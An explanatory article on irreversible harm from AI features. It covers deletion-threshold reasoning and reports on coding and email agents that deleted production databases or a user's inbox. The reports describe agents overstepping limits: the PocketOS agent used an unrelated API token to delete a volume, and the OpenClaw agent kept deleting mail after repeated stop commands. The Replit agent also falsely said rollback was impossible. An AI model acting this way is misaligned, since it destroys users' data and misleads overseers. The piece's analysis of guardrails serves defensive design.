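# Irreversible harm from AI features: deleted data, physical control mistakes and harmful messages

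## What makes a mistake irreversible

An AI feature is a part of a product that uses a trained model's output to suggest, alter or carry out actions. Suggested email replies are only suggestions, because nothing happens until a person taps one. Machine translation alters a message, so the recipient reads words that the sender never wrote. A spam filter that deletes mail and a thermostat that sets a house's temperature by itself both carry out actions. The features with the widest reach are agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a file system, an email account or a cloud service. A tool call is a single request from an agent to an outside program, for example to delete a file or send an email.

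All of these features make mistakes, most of which people can correct. A smaller number cause irreversible harm, meaning damage that people cannot undo without unreasonable expense or effort, either by restoring the earlier state or by taking corrective action later. The same model error can be reversible or irreversible depending on factors outside the model, such as backups, permissions, waiting periods, and whether other people have already read the message.

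### Why designers have to plan for mistakes

In *Why Creating Intelligent Experiences Is Hard*, a chapter of the textbook *Building Intelligent Systems*, Hulten (2018) points out that even a good model with 95% accuracy makes 50,000 mistakes a day in a product with a million daily interactions. Someone who uses a 97% accurate feature 20 times a day encounters an average of 4.2 mistakes a week. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the mistakes are and what the person can do about them, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

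More work on the model helps less than one might expect, because fixing one error usually introduces another. The errors are also often far from the correct result. A human expert who is right 99% of the time tends to make mistakes that a colleague could understand, whereas Hulten describes a smart toaster that browns 99 slices perfectly and does not heat the hundredth at all.

An average accuracy figure also doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, gives the example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector is 99.99% accurate overall but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Retrying doesn't fix this, because such a model usually makes the same mistake on the same input. The chapter advises treating the model as an unreliable component that may be wrong on any prediction, and designing the rest of the product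 around that.

A team can usually adjust which type of error a classifier makes more often. A classifier makes a false positive when it reports something that is not there, and a false negative when it misses something that is. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. For a feature that deletes junk files, the false positive is the worse error, because it destroys a file that somebody wanted.

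The team can also change what happens after a prediction. Hulten's book distinguishes features that automate an action, prompt the user about it, organize a list of options, or annotate the screen. For example, if a home lighting model wrongly predicts that a room is empty, automation leaves people sitting in the dark, a spoken question interrupts them, and a small energy warning on a watch has almost no effect. For a consequential action, the system can use an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action before the system carries it out.

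Another safeguard is a fixed limit outside the model. *Organizing Intelligence* (Hulten, 2018) describes overrides, which are handwritten rules that take precedence over every model in the product. One example is a grill that burns wood pellets. If the grill has released ten pellets in the past five minutes, it releases no more, whatever the model's output. The rule doesn't depend on why the model called for fuel, and it limits the grill to roughly 120 pellets an hour however badly the model performs.

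Hulten wants overrides to remain few, as a backstop against the worst errors, since they need upkeep and can outlive the problems they were meant for. They also suit some harms much better than others. Another example in the same chapter is a list of 15 offensive words or phrases that disqualifies a web page from a collection of funny ones. A grill can count pellets, but a cruel message can consist entirely of polite words. (Industrial plants have a hardware relative of the override, the interlock, a mechanism separate from the AI model that blocks a physical action when a safety condition does not hold.)

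### Restoration, compensation and what remains

Restoration means putting the affected thing back exactly as it was before the action. Compensation is a later action that offsets an effect without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction.

Database engineers needed to distinguish reversible from irreversible actions decades before AI agents existed. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a change of state that happens completely or not at all, survives failures and leaves the data consistent. University lecture slides on that paper, also titled *The Transaction Concept*, sort the actions inside a transaction by what a system must do when the transaction fails. Work on temporary files needs no undoing, database operations must be undone by the system, and "real actions", such as a cash machine handing out banknotes, cannot be undone by software. In an interview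 with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile, and said that such actions can only be compensated for.

The same three outcomes occur with data, machines and messages. Finer scales exist, including a five-level classification of agents' actions, but these three are enough to sort most incidents.

| | Restoration | Compensation | Irreversible harm |
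|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Bringing a deleted file back from the trash | Re-entering lost orders from customers' emails | Loss of the only copy of a manuscript |
| Machines | Setting a thermostat back to its old temperature | Repairing a train after a collision | A death in the collision |
| Messages | Deleting a wrong draft before anyone sends it | Sending a correction after giving the wrong meeting time | A medical result in the hands of an employer |

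The last cell is disclosure, where information has reached someone who should not have it. Deleting the message afterwards removes the text, but that person still knows the information.

Everyday language blurs these classes. In *Dealing with Mistakes*, Hulten (2018) lists three ways a system might do "irreparable harm": deleting important things, melting a furnace, and sending an offensive communication from one user to another. The furnace does not quite belong on that list because its owner can buy another one. Unless the accident injures somebody, the harm can be compensated, though at great expense, so "irreparable" seems to mean something closer to "very bad" here.

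A mistake's severity is separate from its reversibility. Severity is how much damage the mistake does, and reversibility is how much of that damage a later step can remove. Suppose an agent deletes a company's production database at noon, and the company has a snapshot (a saved copy of the system's state) from one minute earlier. The mistake is severe, but the company can reverse nearly all of the damage, except for the minute of missing records and the hours of outage. If a photo app deletes the only copy of a blurred holiday picture, the damage is trivial but permanent.

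The likelihood of an error is a third scale. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guidebook chapter for product designers, assesses the risk of an error separately from the stakes. For instance, doing two things at once raises the risk because the person has less capacity to check the output, while a decision about health or money raises the stakes. Neither of the chapter's two checklists covers whether anyone can undo the result, so a team that relied on them alone would give the same rating to a financial error that the bank can cancel and one that it cannot.

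### The same command, four different answers

Nobody can read reversibility off the action itself. "Delete this folder" may be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on the circumstances.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends partly on who holds a copy of what was changed or deleted. Gray explained to Dr. Dobb's that undo in a word processor works because the program keeps a journal of changes and preserves the old values. Without those values, the program could not undo the change. The copy also has to be stored where the mistake can't affect it, because a backup that the same delete command can remove adds little protection.

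Even when a copy exists, someone needs permission to use it. Hulten's book describes remedies ranging from an undo button, to tracking down and reversing each change by hand, to calling support staff when only an administrator can reverse the action. *Planning for Mistakes* adds the case of a seller who is mistaken for a bot by a fraud detector and has to appeal to a human reviewer or upload a picture of an identity document. The seller's account still exists, and an employee could reopen it in seconds, but the seller can't use it until someone does.

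A reversible mistake can become permanent just because time passes. Soft delete hides deleted data but keeps it recoverable for a set period, perhaps 30 days. A user who notices the mistake on day 29 can undo it in a few clicks, but by day 31 the data is gone. This makes unnoticed mistakes especially dangerous. Google PAIR uses the term "background errors" for cases where the system is not working correctly but neither the user nor the system registers an error. In an example from Hulten's book, a feature changes a computer's settings on its own, and the owner may live with the worse settings for years.

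A mistake can also become irreversible once other people or programs have seen the result or acted on it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth et al., 1990) describes this problem in databases. If one transaction writes a value and another reads it, restoring the old value is not enough, because the effects have already spread. The database must also abort the transaction that read the value, and possibly others that depended on that transaction. This is called cascading aborts. Once a transaction has committed, or become final, the database can no longer abort it.

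Suppose an AI feature misreads an invoice and changes a shop's recorded stock of a lamp from 4 to 40. An employee corrects the database an hour later, but by then the shop has confirmed 30 orders, and it can only cancel most of them, refund the customers and apologise. Email leaves even less time for correction, because "there is no turning back", as Hulten's book puts it, once the message has appeared on the recipient's screen.

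### When to act without asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) of Microsoft Research worked out when LookOut, an email assistant, should act on its own. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment. Mutlu's university lecture slides from spring 2026 still present the paper as the foundational framework for systems that act on their own initiative.

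Let p be the probability that the action is right. B is the benefit of a right action compared with doing nothing, and L is the loss from a wrong action, again compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains p·B and loses (1 − p)·L. So the feature should act without asking only if

p·B > (1 − p)·L

and, collecting the terms in p, only if p > L/(L + B). Horvitz reaches the same threshold from four utilities, one for each combination of acting or not acting with the user wanting the action or not. B and L are the differences between them.

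A feature that automatically deletes files it classifies as junk might save the user 1 minute with each correct deletion. If it wrongly deletes a file that has no copy, the user might spend 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, reconstructing it. If the file can be recovered, restoring it might take 5 minutes. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

| After a wrong deletion | Expected loss L, in minutes | p must exceed |
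|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Recovery works 90% of the time | 104.5 | 99.1% |
| Recovery works 99% of the time | 14.95 | 93.7% |
| Recovery always works | 5 | 83.3% |

The 14.95 minutes is 0.99 × 5 plus 0.01 × 1,000. Ten of those minutes, about two thirds, come from the one case in a hundred in which recovery fails. In this example, the team would do better to test its restores than to speed them up. Cutting the recovery time from 5 minutes to 1 lowers the threshold only from 93.7% to 91.7%, while cutting the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand lowers it to 85.7%.

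Hulten's 95% accurate model falls between the rows of the table. If it makes a million deletions a day, it saves users 950,000 minutes. Without recovery, users lose 50 million minutes to its 50,000 errors. With recovery that works 99% of the time, they lose 747,500 minutes, so the feature saves them time overall even though the model hasn't changed.

The system can also ask the user, and Horvitz sets thresholds for doing nothing at low probabilities, asking in the middle range and acting at high ones. Suppose a prompt takes 6 seconds, or 0.1 minutes, and the user always answers it correctly. Acting silently is then better than asking only when (1 − p)·L is below 0.1, which requires p above 99.99% for the unrecoverable deletion and above 98% for the fully recoverable one. L/(L + B) is therefore only a lower bound on the threshold for silent action, and a quick, reliable prompt raises the threshold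 above it. These figures depend heavily on people answering prompts correctly, and people who see too many prompts start to click them away.

p is probably the least reliable number in the formula. A model's confidence score can be treated as a probability only if someone has calibrated it, and *Planning for Mistakes* warns that even highly confident predictions can be wrong. High thresholds are also hard to verify. To support a claim of 99.9% accuracy at the usual 95% confidence level, a team would need about 3,000 correct deletions in a row, and the result would apply only to files like those tested.

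The calculation leaves out harm to third parties unless someone adds it. The utilities in Horvitz are the user's, which is reasonable for a calendar assistant. But when a feature sends messages, the sender saves a minute while the loss may fall on the recipient or the person the message is about. A designer can add their losses to L, but those people have no say in the figure and never see the approval prompt.

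Some losses, such as a death or the deletion of the only photographs of a dead parent, can't be given a defensible cost. The rule needs one because it applies a general principle stated in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001): choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given a cost for each combination of prediction and truth. Making L enormous doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold then approaches 100% and no real model can meet it.

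For such cases, Hulten abandons thresholds and advises the team to write down the worst things the system could do, have five other people do the same, and assume that the worst will eventually happen. If that outcome is too bad to contemplate, the team should consider building a different system that cannot cause it, whatever the model outputs.

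## Two production databases deleted by coding agents: Replit and PocketOS

A production database holds the live data behind a product, such as its customers' accounts and orders. Programmers normally try out changes in a separate test environment (also called development or staging), where mistakes do no harm. Coding agents are agents that write and run software. In July 2025 and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database while somebody was using the agent for development work. Both companies got their data back, but for a while neither owner had much reason to expect that they would.

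### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online platform where people build and host apps by describing what they want to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app this way. At the time, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, which Lemkin had not realised. Any command the agent ran on the test data therefore also ran on the live data.

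By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code or the data. Software teams can usually enforce a freeze by withdrawing permission to make changes. Replit offered no way to do this, so Lemkin typed instructions to the agent instead. According to SaaStr, his company's site, eleven of them were in capital letters.

On about 17 July, judging by Lemkin's post the next day, the agent ran `npm run db:push` without asking him. Developers commonly set up this command to make a database's tables match the definitions in the code, which can involve removing tables. Lemkin lost 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces his posts.

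When Lemkin then asked about recovering the data, the agent said that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that all earlier versions were gone. Both statements were false. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described rollback as reverting "any database changes" along with the code. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later explained that the agent had no access to the relevant documentation and had generated its answer without any information about the feature. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 18 July he posted that it had worked.

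The shared database had exposed the live data, but it probably also made this recovery possible, because rollback applied to the development environment and the live data was stored there. It is less clear how much work Lemkin lost. heise online reports around 100 hours, but SaaStr gives 100 hours as the time he had spent building before the deletion, so heise online's figure may be a misreading.

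The false answer came closer to causing irreversible harm than the deletion did. If Lemkin had believed it, he would presumably have started re-entering records by hand. A later rollback would then have erased those new records, because it discards everything added after the checkpoint. He told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and said his team had begun giving apps separate development and production databases. He also promised to make the agent search Replit's documentation and to add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit later released this as Plan Mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, since the agent can still make changes in the other mode.

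Replit keeps the development and production databases separate whichever mode the user picks. According to Replit's documentation page *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the production data but cannot change the production database. If the agent changes the structure of the development database, the change reaches production only when a person publishes the app, after a step that flags changes that could remove data. Publishing can still delete live data, because Replit drops the contents of a renamed table if the user publishes without confirming that it is a rename. Some older apps kept using a shared database for development and production until 8 June 2026, when Replit shut those databases down.

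### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway hosted the company's data on a volume, a virtual disk that can be attached to a server.

Crane gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he published on X the day after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key wasn't the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent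 Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with a volume's ID, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API (the interface through which programs give a service instructions), including deleting volumes. Crane writes that nothing warned him of this. The API required no confirmation and deleted volumes immediately, whereas someone who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The volume's backups were deleted with it, and the newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

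The next day, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Companies that had signed up within the past three months were missing from PocketOS's database, but Stripe, the payment processor, continued to bill them.

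Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery, dated 27 April, while Leib's ABC News article, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), dates the recovery to Sunday 26 April. Time zones may explain the difference. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. PocketOS was therefore without its data for two days mainly because it lacked somebody with access to the right copy.

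### Where the accounts differ

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane places a Railway announcement on 23 April, "the day before our incident", and mentions a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives 24 April. Other reported dates seem to be publication dates. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, gives 27 April, and Leib treats the Saturday of Crane's post as the day of the incident.

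Press accounts also disagree about the agent's task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes PocketOS using the agent on live infrastructure, while Crane describes a task in staging, and Railway's account does not contradict him. TechSpot has a point about access, though, because the token worked on production whatever the task was. It remains unexplained how an agent working in staging came to delete a production volume. The agent's later explanation was that it mistook the volume for a staging one and did not check whether the two environments shared it. Neither Crane nor Railway explains where the agent got the volume's number.

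PocketOS recovered its data, though early reports said three months of it were permanently lost. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, says the customer is running again "with all their data", and Crane confirmed the recovery. Tom's Hardware described the data as recovered "apparently in full", and the public evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Even after a complete restoration, PocketOS would still have had to merge in any bookings its customers had entered over the weekend.

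### Backups that share the fate of the original

A rough calculation shows how much protection a company loses when one command can delete both its data and its backup. Suppose that the company has a 1% chance each year of losing its database, and that there is a 1% chance of the backup being unusable when needed. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both in a given year is 0.01%. If one command deletes both, the chance is 1%, and against that command the backup has added nothing. (The figures are illustrative.)

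Crane complains that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself. He quotes its documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that such backups protect against no failure that matters. That is a bit too strong, because although a backup on the same volume could not help once the volume was gone, it would have been useful if a faulty update had scrambled the records and left the volume intact.

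Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, describes the arrangement differently. Railway keeps the backups that customers schedule, and it also keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site in case a data centre fails. The API route the agent used deleted the volume and everything attached to it, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. On this account, the copies survived, but the customer could not see or restore them.

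The recovery proves that a copy survived. In its account, Railway doesn't specify whether it was one of PocketOS's own scheduled backups or a disaster backup, so Crane may well have been right about where his own backups were. The surviving copy would have made little difference to him that weekend, because more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether a recovery was possible.

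Another customer seems to have fared worse. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same `volumeDelete` request on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The customer asked whether Railway could recover the data, even from a backup of its own infrastructure. A Railway employee answered that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Railway may have had none for that volume, or its staff may not have looked.

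LMG Security, a consultancy, suggests asking whether an agent or attacker with access to production could also destroy the means of recovery. A copy stored elsewhere under different credentials passes this test. If PocketOS had made such a copy every night, it would have lost less than a day of bookings, regardless of what Railway stored and where.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent generated several paragraphs listing its instructions and stating that it had violated every one. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the agent going "on the record". Replit's agent had produced similar text for Lemkin, including a statement that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. SaaStr repeats this explanation for the deletion.

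Neither text is good evidence of what caused the deletions. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. If Crane put his question in the original session, that text included the rules, the delete command and a question that assumed a fault. An apology that matches the rules to the actions is a very likely continuation, whatever happened inside the model when it generated the command. The model has no dependable record of its reasons, apart from any notes it wrote along the way.

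ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, which draws on an interview with Crane, raises the question of whether the explanation came from the same session or a new one. In a new session, the model would have been commenting on the incident much as an outside reader might.

The system rule quoted in the agent's confession doesn't quite apply. It forbids destructive "git commands", which change a project's stored version history, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command. Crane's own project rules did include a broader ban on destructive commands, according to ServiceNow, so the agent did act against its instructions. The rules file and the log are enough to support that conclusion without the confession.

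The Replit agent's claim that the rollback was impossible is a better check on how far to trust such statements. It was just as fluent, but Lemkin could test it, unlike the agent's statement that it "panicked," and it was false.

An agent's explanation can still be useful as a list of things to check. The session log shows which files the agent opened and which requests it sent, and the provider's records show which requests arrived. To find out why the agent chose deletion, a team would have to rerun the task many times, changing one thing at a time (such as removing the token or rewording a rule), and count the deletions. No account of either incident includes such a test.

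### Which single change would have prevented the loss

People have blamed the model, the customer's set-up and the provider's interface for the PocketOS loss. Those involved mostly blame others. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cooper told ABC News about a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions, though he acknowledged that the API lacked the delay. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, says the systems around the model failed, not the model itself.

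A fairer way to compare these explanations is to take each possible change and ask what it would have achieved alone.

| Change | Who could make it | Likely result on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| A better model or firmer instructions | Anthropic, Cursor or Crane | A lower chance of deletion, by an unknown amount |
| No token in a file that the agent can read | Crane | No deletion, unless the agent found another credential |
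| A token that can only manage domains | Railway | No deletion |
| A confirmation that only a person can give | Railway | No deletion, if the person reads the request and refuses |
| A 48-hour delay for the volume and its backups | Railway | A deletion that Crane could cancel within minutes |
| A nightly copy with separate credentials | Crane | An outage and the loss of up to a day's data |

The model certainly contributed. The agent took a destructive step that nobody had requested, so ServiceNow's claim that the model didn't fail is hard to accept. But Crane was already paying for Anthropic's flagship, so he hadn't overlooked a better model. He had also written explicit rules, and the agent deleted the volume anyway. Written instructions make some outputs less likely, but they don't make an action impossible.

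Crane could have kept the token out of a readable file and kept a recent copy of the data outside Railway, but he did not know what the token could do. He and Railway disagree about whether he could have chosen a narrower one. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers can create tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, down to one environment, and that Crane's had the broadest scope. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

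Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped. The limits that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing a live service's domains would presumably have to work in production, where it could still have deleted the volume. Railway did offer finer permissions through OAuth, a separate login system for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. A useful limit on the token in Crane's file would have let it change domains and nothing else. Security engineers call the general principle least privilege, meaning that each program gets only the permissions its task requires.

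The same reasoning applies to separating test from production. Replit had one database for both. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could reach a credential that worked in both staging and production. Separate environments also need separate credentials, or an agent can cross from one to the other without anybody noticing.

The strongest case is against Railway's interface. The company had already built a delay for deletions, which an engineering post by Abdelwahab had described by February 2026, but the API skipped the delay. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so even a one-hour delay would have been long enough. A delay works whatever the reason for the request, so it would also have helped antjanlaban, whose post does not mention an agent. When Crane first raised the alarm, Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", although his own support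 staff had described it as documented behaviour less than two weeks before.

A confirmation step is less certain to work. If the API asked only for the volume's name, an agent could supply it as easily as a person could, so Crane wants confirmation by text message, email or another channel the agent can't control. Even that could fail, because people approve prompts out of habit.

For PocketOS, the best single change to avoid losing data was a delay before deletion that covered the backups as well as the volume, and the best way to prevent the deletion itself was a token limited to domains. For Replit, separate databases would have achieved both, because the agent had no need to write to live data. Replit already had a working undo, but the agent had told Lemkin there wasn't one.

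### What Railway and Cursor changed afterwards

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. These changes directly address what happened to PocketOS. Abdelwahab promised only to review how tokens are created, to make each level of access obvious, which falls short of the per-operation limits Crane had demanded. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread sungkhum started after the incident, users were still asking for keys with narrower access.

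Abdelwahab's post also promotes a feature called Guardrails, which lets a company's administrators turn off certain actions for other team members. The two policies available when he wrote restricted public web domains and network proxies, so neither would have prevented the deletion of a volume.

Railway also wants agents to connect through its MCP server instead of using its API directly. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The server issues short-lived tokens, so no long-lived token has to be stored in a file, and the user chooses which projects the agent can access. Abdelwahab says that because the server has a fixed set of tools, it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue".

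A fixed set of tools cannot guarantee that much, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing. Railway also has a built-in agent, which according to Abdelwahab submits every destructive operation for review before it takes effect. But in the forum thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reported that this agent had deleted a database and the disk that held its data when asked to analyse a connection error. The thread has no replies and the user later marked it as solved, so the report remains unverified.

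When Railway announced its changes, Tom's Hardware had seen no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Cursor later introduced a new way of deciding which actions its agent may take without asking. It presented this mainly as a way to let the agent work longer with fewer approval prompts, and no evidence links it to PocketOS.

The new mode, described in Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, puts each command through up to three checks. A command on the user's approved list runs immediately. Any other command runs in a sandbox, a closed-off space with limited access to files and the network, if it can. The rest go to a classifier, a second language model that receives the user's current request and any custom instructions. The classifier can allow the command, send the agent back to try another approach, or leave the decision to the user. On 22 June, Cursor (2026) brought the mode to its command-line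 tool, and Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded it as the default the next day.

This might have stopped the PocketOS deletion. The agent sent its request with `curl`, a common program for contacting web services. A sandbox without access to Railway would have blocked the request, and a classifier that compared the volume deletion with the agent's routine staging task would have had a good chance of flagging it. But if Crane had put `curl` on his list of approved commands, as a developer easily might, the command would have run without either check.

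Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Neither figure measures how many destructive commands the mode lets through. According to Tech Dev Notes, Cursor's documentation describes the approved list and the classifier as best-effort guardrails, "not hard security boundaries".

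## Personal mail and files deleted by agents

Lemkin and Crane each depended on a provider that turned out to have another copy of their data. People who let an agent work on their own mail or laptop often have no other copy and no support staff to call.

### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computer and instruct through a chat app. It can read and send email, manage a calendar and run commands on the machine. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran hers on a Mac mini. She had tried it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested messages to archive or delete and left the decision to her. She then asked it to do the same with her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

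The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Screenshots Yue posted on 23 February, described by Willison (2026), show the agent running commands that searched her Gmail account and moved messages to the trash. One command was labelled "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

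Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and explained how the agent had lost her instruction to wait. Her explanation doesn't cover the three messages telling it to stop, which were only minutes old.

### How the instruction to wait was lost

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Standing instructions, tool descriptions and the result of every tool call count toward this limit, as Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains for a different agent product. An agent that reads a lot of email therefore fills its window quickly.

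When the context window is nearly full, the software around the model has a model summarise the older part of the conversation, and the agent continues with that summary and the most recent messages. This is called context compaction. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026) described this method shortly before Yue's incident. By her account, her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary did not preserve her instruction.

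OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a more recent version of the documentation, adds that the full conversation stays on disk. The model was no longer receiving Yue's instruction when the agent emptied her inbox, but if OpenClaw already kept full conversations in February, the instruction was still in a file on the Mac mini.

A summary that drops part of an instruction may do more harm than one that drops all of it. If the summary keeps "clear out old mail" but drops "wait for approval", the agent still has a reason to delete mail but no instruction to ask first, whereas without either part it has no reason to delete anything. The commands in the screenshots are consistent with a partial loss, but only the summary could confirm it, and Yue does not appear to have published it.

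A rough calculation shows how weeks of successful trials could have given no warning. Suppose an email takes up 500 tokens and the model has a window of 200,000. OpenClaw now starts compaction at about 75% of a window that size, or 150,000 tokens, which is 300 emails. A toy inbox of 100 emails would use only 50,000 tokens, so a trial in a fresh conversation would stay well below that point. Three trials in the same conversation would reach it, because the earlier results still count. (The size of the emails and of the window are illustrative.)

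Her explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, points out that no public evidence independently shows compaction caused the loss. Yue also said the agent's instruction files may have contributed. She had earlier removed every line she could find telling it to "be proactive", but she wasn't sure she had found them all.

OpenClaw has since made this kind of loss less likely. When a conversation is too long for the summarising model to read in full, OpenClaw now reserves a quarter of that model's input for the user's older messages. It also keeps a copy of the current request through repeated compactions. But if summaries keep failing quality checks, it stores the best one available and shows a warning. The documentation describes this fallback as "deliberately lossy" and says that pending requests may drop out of the model's context.

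### Whether the mail was recoverable

Yue's deleted messages were probably recoverable. The commands in the screenshots moved them to the trash, where Gmail keeps deleted messages for 30 days before removing them permanently, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Yue would have had until late March to restore them, unless a later command emptied the trash. There is no public account of whether she restored them.

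Restoring them could still have been tedious, because the trash would also have held messages Yue had deleted herself. But in this case Gmail's soft delete protected her better than her instruction did, and it didn't depend on the agent's memory.

### Putting the limit outside the conversation

After the incident, the agent apologised and said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must show the plan and get approval before acting. A saved note is more likely than a chat message to survive compaction, but it doesn't make a deletion impossible. Neither did Crane's written rules or Yue's original instruction, which was just as clear.

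OpenClaw's security documentation describes instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives at the start, as "soft guidance only". Hard enforcement has to come from tool restrictions, approval prompts and sandboxes. The passage is about attackers who hide instructions in emails and web pages, but it also applies to an instruction that compaction removes.

OpenClaw already had approval prompts for commands in February. They work outside the model, so compaction can't remove them. But by default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's machine without asking, which its developers call "intentional UX" (user experience) for a personal assistant. Users can block all commands, allow only those on an approved list, or allow everything, and they can separately require a prompt before every command. If Yue had required these prompts, the agent would have had to ask before its first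 deletion.

An approved list might not have been enough, because the agent read and deleted mail with the same command-line program, `gog`. A list that allowed `gog` for reading could also have allowed it for deleting. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* similarly warns that its tool restrictions go by a tool's name, not its effects, so an agent that may run commands can still change files even if the user has turned off the file-writing tool.

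The safest arrangement for Yue's task would have been a login that could read mail but not move or delete it. The agent could then have written a list of suggestions, and a separate program could have deleted the messages she ticked. Losing her instruction left the agent free to delete mail, whereas it couldn't have deleted anything if the login had stopped working. OpenClaw's approvals now follow the same principle, and the software refuses a command by default if it can't reach a screen on which to ask the user.

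### Stopping an agent from a phone

Yue's messages probably failed because OpenClaw did not recognise them as commands to stop. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, until then, a message ended the run only if it consisted entirely of `/stop` or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match because of the second word, but "stop" alone might well have worked.

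The software treats any other message as conversation. According to a description from July 2026, OpenClaw by default delivers such a message only after the agent has finished its current tool calls. One of the commands on Yue's screen carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that command was a single tool call, it could have deleted many emails before the model received her message. It isn't clear whether the February version handled messages the same way, or whether the model received them and ignored them.

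OpenClaw expanded its list of stop phrases in a release that Openclaw Newsletter dates to about two days after Yue's post. According to the release notes, OpenClaw (2026), the list now includes "stop openclaw", "please stop" and several similar phrases, with or without exclamation marks, and covers other languages. It also includes "do not do that", which the earlier code change had deliberately left as ordinary conversation. The notes don't mention Yue, but all three of her commands would now stop the agent.

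This addresses her particular phrases more than the underlying problem. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* does not include "stop deleting my emails", which a user might naturally type, and it no longer includes "wait". The same page tells users to ask the agent to end any processes it has left running in the background, but the agent may not be responding.

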